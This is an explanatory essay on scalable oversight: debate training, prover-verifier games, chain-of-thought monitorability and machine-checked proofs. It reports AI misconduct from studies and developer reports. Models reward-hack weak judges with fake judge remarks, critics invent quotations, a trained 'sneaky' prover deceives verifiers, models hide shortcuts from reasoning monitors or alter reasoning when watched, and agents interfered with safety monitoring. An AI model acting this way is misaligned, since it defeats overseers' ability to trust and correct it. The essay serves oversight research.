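In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. The judge saw only the solution in the comparison condition, but also saw a critic's objections in the debate condition, where the trained model learned to write both the solutions and the objections.

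Without a critic, the model learned to cheat. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed high. The model solved 74.7% of problems at its peak, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weaker judge alone and training on the known answers. Sustaining accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

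This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters with a weaker judge, and their critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the other debater's answers improved.

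A short length limit gives the judge less to read and makes it harder for debaters to win by volume, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. The best length for a human judge is unknown because no person judged these debates.

In another experiment by Kenton and colleagues, better judgment in the critic didn't automatically produce explanations that the judge would accept. They gave the critic the correct verdicts during training, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn much from it.

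As in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, an extra round made no difference with the standard judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, letting the other side reply to the critic helped. The critic had begun to invent quotations and make false accusations, and the other side could expose these in its reply. A judge that is easy to deceive may therefore need the longer debate.

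### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the stronger system pulls ahead. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight, and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

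**1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))**

When the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins about 1% of the time. A model's rating in a particular game can rise faster or slower than its general ability, so the researchers measured both.

They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The chain holds only if every link does, so if each of three links holds 90% of the time, the chain holds 73% of the time. The figures below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the number of links that gives the chain the best chance of holding.

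| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Reading the debate made the judge less than two percentage points more accurate than picking a side at random, which is right half the time. Debate's apparent lead over the other games comes largely from this high baseline, since random play almost never succeeds in them. Engels and colleagues found that success generally fell further with larger capability gaps, and in debate it levelled off near 50%.

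On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. This is hopeful, because it might mean that persuasive skill alone doesn't win debates. Recchia and colleagues suggest a less hopeful explanation, that better judges may simply have known more of the answers, since the questions didn't get harder as the judges improved. All the judges were models, so the experiment didn't measure how long people take to judge.

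### When a debate is worth reading

Whether debate saves time depends on what happens to the answers the judge rejects. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and an expert needs two hours to examine one thoroughly. Examining them all would take 2,000 hours. Instead, a less expert judge could read a short debate about each answer and send only the rejected ones to the expert. The table uses the judges' accuracy and the length of the debates from two of the experiments, and assumes that judges are equally good at recognising right and wrong answers.

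| | Accuracy as in Michael and colleagues (84%) | Accuracy as in Carro and colleagues (57.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent reading debates | 70 | 42 |
| Answers sent to the expert | 194 | 432 |
| Hours of the expert's time | 388 | 863 |
| Wrong answers caught | 42 | 29 |
| Wrong answers caught by examining the same number at random | 10 | 22 |

In the first case, debate catches most of the wrong answers using less than a quarter of the time. In the second, it is only slightly better than a random sample. Without an expert to examine the rejected answers, even the judge with 84% accuracy could do harm, by rejecting 152 right answers to stop 42 wrong ones. A company buying routine work would do better to accept every answer unless accepting a wrong one cost more than about 3.6 times as much as rejecting a right one.

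The experiments' results conflict mainly because only some judges had something to check that was easier than the original problem. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates could see a genuine quotation that settled the question, and the successful models in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could test an objection against the program or puzzle in front of them. Carro and colleagues' judges couldn't look anything up and mostly had to decide which of two fluent accounts sounded more likely.

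None of these experiments measured how long people took to judge reasoning that they could read in full but not follow unaided. People would most need debate to save them time in that situation, and the closest evidence that it could comes from the gains with model judges on problems they could see in full.

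## Training models to write answers people can check

Debate saves a judge's time by adding an opponent who points out the faults in an expert's answer. Another way is to train the expert to write answers whose faults are easier to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI on grade-school math problems and timed people as they checked the solutions.

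The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became much better at the problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, so its solutions grew longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

People had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They could do this reliably for solutions the model wrote before this training. They were slower and less accurate with the later solutions, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checks are most needed.

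### A game with a deceiver

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that look convincing, and a "sneaky" prover tries to do the same with wrong ones. A verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be right. One model plays both provers, with its role set in the instructions.

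The training aims for two properties, which real models can only approximate. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model like the prover could write.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. They train a fresh verifier to score the right ones higher.
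2. They train a fresh prover against that verifier, in both roles and on different problems.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection and begin the next round.

The reward in the second step depends on the role, the answer and the verifier's score. In the table, v is that score minus the average score for its batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Role and answer | Reward if v is above zero | Reward otherwise |
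|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right | +v | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −v | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | +v | −1 |
| Sneaky, right | −v | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses a point for a right answer that the verifier rates as less convincing than average. This penalty discourages the unintelligible solutions that came from rewarding correctness alone.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds of training. An early solution rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet if one gallon covers 400. It set up the division correctly but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so concluded that the job needed four gallons instead of three. A verifier has to check the arithmetic to catch that error.

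A verifier might learn to recognise the two provers' writing styles instead of checking their answers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened when they tried another reward, which ranked giving a right or wrong answer, depending on the prover's role, above convincing the verifier. With the reward in the table, a tiny model could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last.

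The game also depended on the verifier's size, and worked well when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Poor settings might explain both failures, but Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work. If so, a prover could become so capable that this method no longer keeps its work legible to a given reader. Developers can use a larger verifier, but they can't make the people who read the answers more capable.

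### What legibility costs

In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the training rounds went on. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover now solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model had made solutions easier for people to check.

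The same training may make a model better at deceiving people. In a pilot study, people found it harder to judge the sneaky prover's solutions from later rounds. But only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

The helpful prover also remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The accuracy a model loses when it learns to write checkable answers is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a tax of 20 percentage points.

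Whether the tax is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a company needs 100 answers, each worth $100 if it is right. It could accept all of the more accurate model's answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Or it could spend $10 checking each of the legible model's answers and keep only the 60 right ones. If the checks are perfect, the second choice brings in $5,000. The first brings in $8,000 minus the harm from 20 wrong answers, so the legible model is better only if each wrong answer does more than $150 of harm.

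A buyer of routine work might reasonably refuse this tax, but a supervisor guarding against a blackout would gladly accept it if the checks caught the dangerous errors. The real threshold would be higher than $150 because the checkers in the experiment weren't perfect and could still catch some errors in the less legible solutions.

These figures come from easy problems and a model that is now old, so they give little evidence of how much performance a current model would lose by making its work on a hard design legible. The method also requires problems with known answers, because researchers train the provers and the verifier on solutions marked right or wrong. Researchers would have to hope that the clear writing carried over to questions nobody can answer yet.

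### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might arise because their prover had to reach the answer and justify it in the same text. A person can avoid this difficulty by solving a problem on scrap paper and then writing a clean copy.

In their version, Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator receives the right answer, so that it can avoid giving it, and writes a convincing case for a wrong one.

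The objective for the two translators, averaged over all problems, is

**½ × r(v, the answer matches the solver's) + ½ × r(v′, the answer is wrong)**

Here v and v′ are the verifier's scores for the ordinary and the sneaky translation. The reward r is always higher when the condition beside the score holds than when it doesn't. When the condition holds, r also rises with the score. The verifier's objective is to score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Kim and Lee prove that at the game's equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translations with right answers, and no translation can make it accept a wrong answer.

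| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell, compared with a drop of nearly 35 points in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of that gap may have a simpler cause, which is that the single prover could not reason privately before writing its proof. Letting it do so might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

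Kim and Lee found the translations shorter and better organised after two rounds, but they didn't test them on human checkers, so it is also unclear whether people benefit. Their models were small even for 2024.

The solver got about 430 of every 1,000 problems wrong, and the translator had to write up those answers too, mistakes included. In training, Kim and Lee reduced the reward when a translation made a wrong answer look especially convincing. This penalty should help keep the flaw visible, though applying it again depends on knowing the right answer.

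A more basic difficulty is that the translation may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, and the objective doesn't require the translation to keep any of the solver's steps. The translator could supply a sound derivation even if the solver had guessed the answer or memorized it from its training data. Likewise, an official who awards a contract to a friend can ask a lawyer to write defensible reasons for the choice, and those reasons won't reveal the friendship even if they are good.

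### Reasoning that comes almost free

Many current models already write out their working, called a chain of thought, in more or less ordinary language before answering. Writing it helps the model reach its answer, so providing it as an explanation takes almost no extra computation. Its value to a reader depends on whether it is complete and whether people can follow it.

A model's written reasoning is often incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) that slipped a hint into the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. But work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, as with a long calculation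 it can't do without writing it down.

Even when the working is all there, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. Du and colleagues measured this by stopping a model after each step of its reasoning and having it continue from there 50 times. They counted how often it reached its original answer, and defined the importance of a step as

**chance of that answer after the step − chance before it**

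In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have misread the problem, and later that it might have put a point in the wrong place. The second remark uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%, while the first made no difference, even though the two look equally important.

Other language models picked out the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed. Training a model for this task helped a great deal on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on those with right ones. Du and colleagues studied small models, mostly with their extended "thinking" mode switched off, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

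Some solutions have no decisive step for a reader to find. The right answer was already the likely outcome at the first step, and stayed so throughout, in 61% of one model's solutions with thinking mode on and 24% with it off. The reasoning may still have been necessary, since the model wrote more of it each time the researchers restarted the model.

A reader therefore can't safely skip to the important part. With thinking mode on, the reasoning ran to hundreds of steps and sometimes more than a thousand. If each step had 20 words, 600 steps would take about 50 minutes to read at average speed, not counting time to think about them. Developers mostly leave this reading to other AI models, called monitors, and people need to look only at what the monitors flag.

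### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

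According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

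In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and wasn't part of training any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not apply to larger runs.

Readability can also decline without such an accident. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that some models' reasoning has drifted from standard English. When OpenAI published an account of agents that had interfered with its safety monitoring, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the agents' reasoning. These are translations too, and a reader who can't follow the original has to trust them.

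The leading developers' reports from autumn 2026 are mostly discouraging. OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that monitors could learn less from its reasoning than from earlier models' reasoning. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which makes it less safe to assume that models write down whatever they need. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Each company relies largely on its own tests and measures, so Davies and Bearman caution against comparing the results directly.

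Some models can also change their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it. OpenAI reported that Astra is substantially better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at it than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it, and hiding its reasoning might make it worse at the task. But a supervisor can no longer assume that hiding its reasoning is too difficult for a model.

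### Readable, checkable and faithful

An explanation can have any of three properties without the others.

| Property | What it means | An example that lacks another property |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The reader can follow the text | A fluent account of an obscure law, whose claims the reader can't verify |
| Checkable | The reader would notice if the answer were wrong | The two factors of a huge number, which anyone can multiply together but which don't show how someone found them |
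| Faithful | The text reflects the computation that produced the answer | A complete record of a neural network's arithmetic, which nobody could follow |

Researchers use "legibility" to mean different things. Kirchner and colleagues measured it by whether people judged solutions correctly, which is closest to checkability. Davies and Bearman recommend a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which measures only whether reasoning is readable.

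Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to test, because reasoning can fail to be faithful in different ways. Davies and Bearman list three:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Hints can expose this, if the model follows them and says nothing.
- The model may need to write something in order to compute the answer, while the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can look for this by changing or removing parts of the text and seeing whether the answer suffers as it should.
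- The model may hide information in its choice of words. If it does worse after someone rewords its reasoning without changing the apparent meaning, the original wording was doing hidden work.

A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, and none of the three leading developers publishes results for the full set.

The experiments support a rough division of the three properties between trade and oversight, though this division is an inference. Someone who buys an answer mainly needs to be able to check it. If a utility can confirm that a new grid layout keeps voltages within limits, it doesn't matter whether the system found the layout by careful reasoning or by luck. A good translator would serve this buyer well. Building or extending the design is executive use in Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, and the engineers who do it also need a readable explanation.

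Faithfulness starts to matter to buyers when their checks are incomplete. A program may pass every test only because the model wrote special code for those tests. Faithful reasoning could reveal this before the program fails in use.

Oversight needs faithfulness much more, because a supervisor wants to know what a system is trying to do and what it might do next time, and can learn little about either from a correct, checkable answer. The reasoning also has to be readable, at least to a monitor. It needn't be complete, since one candid sentence about disabling a safety check may be reason enough to stop an agent. OpenAI has said that if it had been monitoring its agents' reasoning, it would probably have caught their attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

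These needs can conflict. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model to reason legibly may make it less accurate and may also encourage it to hide its intentions. The accident at Google is a small example of the second danger. A developer could avoid much of the conflict by leaving the solver's reasoning alone, so that monitors have the best chance of learning from it, and training a translator to write a separate version for customers to check.

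Customers would then see only the translation. Developers have reason to withhold the raw reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving qualified outsiders, such as governments and independent evaluators, access to the raw reasoning. Some developers have already shared theirs with the evaluator METR under agreed terms.

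This arrangement is useful only while the reasoning remains informative. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report how much better a monitor does when it can read a model's reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions. A drop in that difference matters little if monitors have become better at judging actions. But if the reasoning has become uninformative, supervisors will have to infer a system's intentions from its behaviour, which could take far more of their time.

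## Machine-checked proofs: certainty without understanding

Mathematicians don't have to trust a language model's written reasoning if the model also supplies a machine-checked proof, meaning one written in a formal language and verified step by step by a computer program. AI systems wrote many such proofs in 2026, some for very famous problems. People could often be sure a theorem was true before anyone understood why. These cases show how much work people still have when a machine does nearly all the checking.

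### What the computer verifies

Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean. A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, however fluently it is written. People can therefore accept a proof from a system they don't trust at all, which neither debate nor legible writing allows.

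Formal proofs used to take people years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, which would have taken more than 500 work-years at the pace of the Kepler proof. This comparison overstates the AI's output, because machine-written proofs tend to be longer than necessary. Pruning cut another machine-written proof, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, from 500,000 lines to 200,000.

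A proof this large is hard even to run. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, reports that Anthropic asked the blogger to look at the Fermat proof. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. AI systems became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and some people worried that a system asked for a proof might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that the checker's logic is sound. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

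Con-leche could still go wrong if the software that compiles and runs it has a fault. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, therefore recommends a second version built with different tools, because the same fault is unlikely to exist in both. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's library of nearly 300,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds, so running several checkers is practical for most proofs.

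### Whether it is the right theorem

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena shows how easily someone could misstate this in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero. A version that covers all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts that version as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it.

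A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it will still pass. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The formal statement should be that, for infinitely many n, n is prime and n + 2 is prime. If the author types "or" instead of "and", the statement follows easily from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think the original problem had been solved.

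The work needed to check a statement depends on how many new definitions it uses. Xena gives figures for two hard cases, which the table compares with Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Theorem | Lean code involved, beyond Mathlib | Code a person must read to judge the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | About two lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines behind the statement | About 5,600 lines |
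| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines | Up to all of it |

At a hypothetical pace of 100 lines an hour, 5,600 lines would take 56 hours to read, and 13 million would take about 65 working years. Machine checking therefore saves a great deal of reading, but someone who knows both Lean and the subject must still do the rest.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. An AI system built by the start-up Axiom proved it in Lean, using definitions from a library that AI had also written. According to a post on the Xena blog, its author had not, as of November, met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's exceptional groups. The author considers the system's success in proving the statement the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

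This is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list. It is much weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too many groups, since the theorem would then be weaker but still provable. A dishonest AI system that wrote its own definitions could use them to hide a weak statement, so a supervisor would have to read the definitions even if the kernel had accepted everything.

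### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, far more than people could quickly check. They covered 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts included some Lean code.

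A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, and a kernel catches this kind of error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected statements or clarified assumptions.

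The Lean code didn't always cover a paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code never states the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

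By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the basic tests on many of these papers. Nothing prevented people from doing so, and Xena's author had no reason to expect failures. This suggests that human attention was scarcer than proofs. But many of the results may have interested few people, and AI systems could run some of the tests themselves.

### Five physicists and one theorem

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning it has an exact mathematical definition. Physicists base much of their account of nature's forces on work Yang and Mills published in 1954, but nobody had proved that the quantum version was well defined in four dimensions.

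OpenAI gave this result to a team of five outside "shepherds", including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the problem. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese column, lists their duties as understanding the proof, verifying it, writing an account that people could follow, checking the credit given to earlier work and deciding how to release the material.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory, so the team had to devise stronger tests, which the proof then passed. They also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work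 it relied on, a problem that a proof checker would not detect.

In an update in early November, Douglas and colleagues described their work as comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that the team was holding back the 1,147-page informal proof while it checked the Lean version, although mathematicians were pressing for publication. At an hour a page, one person would need more than half a working year to read it.

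On 25 November, the team released all its remaining material, marked as unassessed. It planned to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help physicists understand the results. After a month, five experts had established that the theorem was true and was the right one, but most of the explaining was still to come. The month is only a rough measure of the effort, because part of it was spent deciding when to publish.

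### The work that follows a proof

Computer scientists have also had to make sense of proofs that AI found. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody had found one with a smaller exponent. Claude discovered a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) write that they then worked to "understand, simplify, strengthen, and extend" it. Claude also verified the paper's main results in Lean.

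For a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the count by only about 1%, and the method's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh this saving. The result is valuable mainly for its idea. Once Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the idea, they could apply it to a similar problem called 3XOR, even though nobody knows how to turn 3XOR into 3SUM. A Lean proof about 3SUM would have assured them that the theorem was true, but they needed to know how the method worked to use it elsewhere, which Dewatripont and Tirole call executive use.

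Alman and Vassilevska Williams also gave up some speed to make the paper easier to read, leaving out slightly faster but much more complicated methods that they had found with Claude's help. They avoided the field's specialised language in the main part so that non-experts could follow it. They had tried similar approaches before without success, so they probably found Claude's method much easier to absorb than most readers would.

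Nine days after that paper appeared, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, offered an easier version with a smaller speed-up. Both papers rely on a quick way to calculate selected entries in a large table, where each entry combines a row of one set of numbers with a column of another. Karingula and Lovett reduce this to a short rule:

**entry = sum of six shared products − one private product**

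Many entries use the same products. The table has 6/k of these shared products per entry, where k is a whole number that the user chooses, so k = 100 gives six for every 100 entries. The method calculates a private product only for an entry that someone wants, which avoids most of the work of filling in the whole table. A larger k means more sharing but also more work to prepare.

Karingula and Lovett directed a large group of AI agents in a search for possible simplifications, judged the results, and then refined the proof and its explanation with ChatGPT and Codex. This simplification took days rather than years, so AI can speed up explanation as well as discovery.

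Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's system has sometimes solved an open research problem and produced a Lean proof in about 24 hours, and that human mathematicians then write the academic explanation.

Models can also write a first explanation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, each of those ten results came with a Lean certificate and a walkthrough of the model's reasoning. If the formal statement is right, a persuasive but faulty walkthrough can waste a reader's time but can't lead them to accept a false theorem, which puts the reader in a better position than the people in the experiments on overreliance.

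### Whether people still need to understand

Mathematicians disagree about how much is missing when a theorem has a proof but no human explanation. Hales most values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". An engineer who uses a theorem to design a bridge needs it to be true, but may never read the proof, even if a person wrote it.

Machine checking could also leave people more time for understanding. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. With Lean, mathematicians can build on a stranger's work without rechecking it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI and Lean to verify papers and improve the research in them, and explains how others can do the same.

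Formal checking sometimes leads directly to understanding. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof he still had some doubts about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said afterwards that the project had helped him see why the argument worked. But people wrote that formal proof and discussed it with him as they worked. Readers are unlikely to learn as much from 13 million lines that a machine wrote in 11 days.

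Other mathematicians see the speed itself as a threat. 金融界 reports that after OpenAI's October release, an association of professional mathematicians called on colleagues to stop working with the company and return to a science centred on human understanding. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but opposes doing it as fast as possible, which it says would probably cause lasting damage. Hales describes one project whose founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines of formal mathematics, 400,000 times as much as Mathlib holds now.

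Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October took a middle position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject guide the formal libraries. It also calls for more ways to publish explanations and for universities to change what they reward. The report acknowledges that many of its proposals may temporarily add to the work of university staff.

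Much of this disagreement depends on who will use the theorems. If people are going to extend them, someone has to understand how the proofs work, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did. If AI systems also extend them, mathematics could advance without human understanding, and people would value that understanding mostly for its own sake. Even then, they would need to understand enough to decide which theorems to ask for and to recognise when a statement is too weak.

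### Goals that are hard to state exactly

Outside mathematics, this method is most promising for software, because people can state some programs' goals exactly. A proof checker like con-leche should never accept a proof of a false statement. Breitner and Claude could turn that requirement into a theorem about the program, so users don't have to read its code to trust its logic.

An ordinary website is harder to specify. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site built entirely in Lean, with success defined as passing two official sets of tests. The developer proved only a few properties of the site and judged that it could "partly" be made correct by construction. A developer could state as a theorem that no user can ever edit another's articles, but it would be much harder to state that the site is pleasant to use, or that the tests cover everything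 users will try.

A computer could prove that a plan for a power grid keeps voltages within limits in a given model of the network. But the proof would cover only what the model includes, as with the simulators in the grid study.

In medicine, a correct proof may do little to settle which treatment a patient should choose. Suppose an AI system recommends surgery that carries a 3% risk of death and otherwise gives the patient six good years, while a drug gives five. Surgery offers 0.97 × 6 = 5.82 good years on average, so a computer could prove that it is better by that measure. If the risk at the local hospital is really 20%, the average falls to 4.8 years and the drug is better. The proof would still be valid, but it would rest on the wrong risk. The patient might also prefer five certain years to a gamble on six, and no calculation can show that this preference is mistaken.

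With a public policy, people also disagree about the goal. If a city wants a fair charge for driving into the centre, residents may disagree about whether "fair" means that everyone pays the same, that richer drivers pay more, or that people with no bus service pay less. A computer could instantly check a scheme against any of these definitions, but the city would first have to do the harder job of choosing one.
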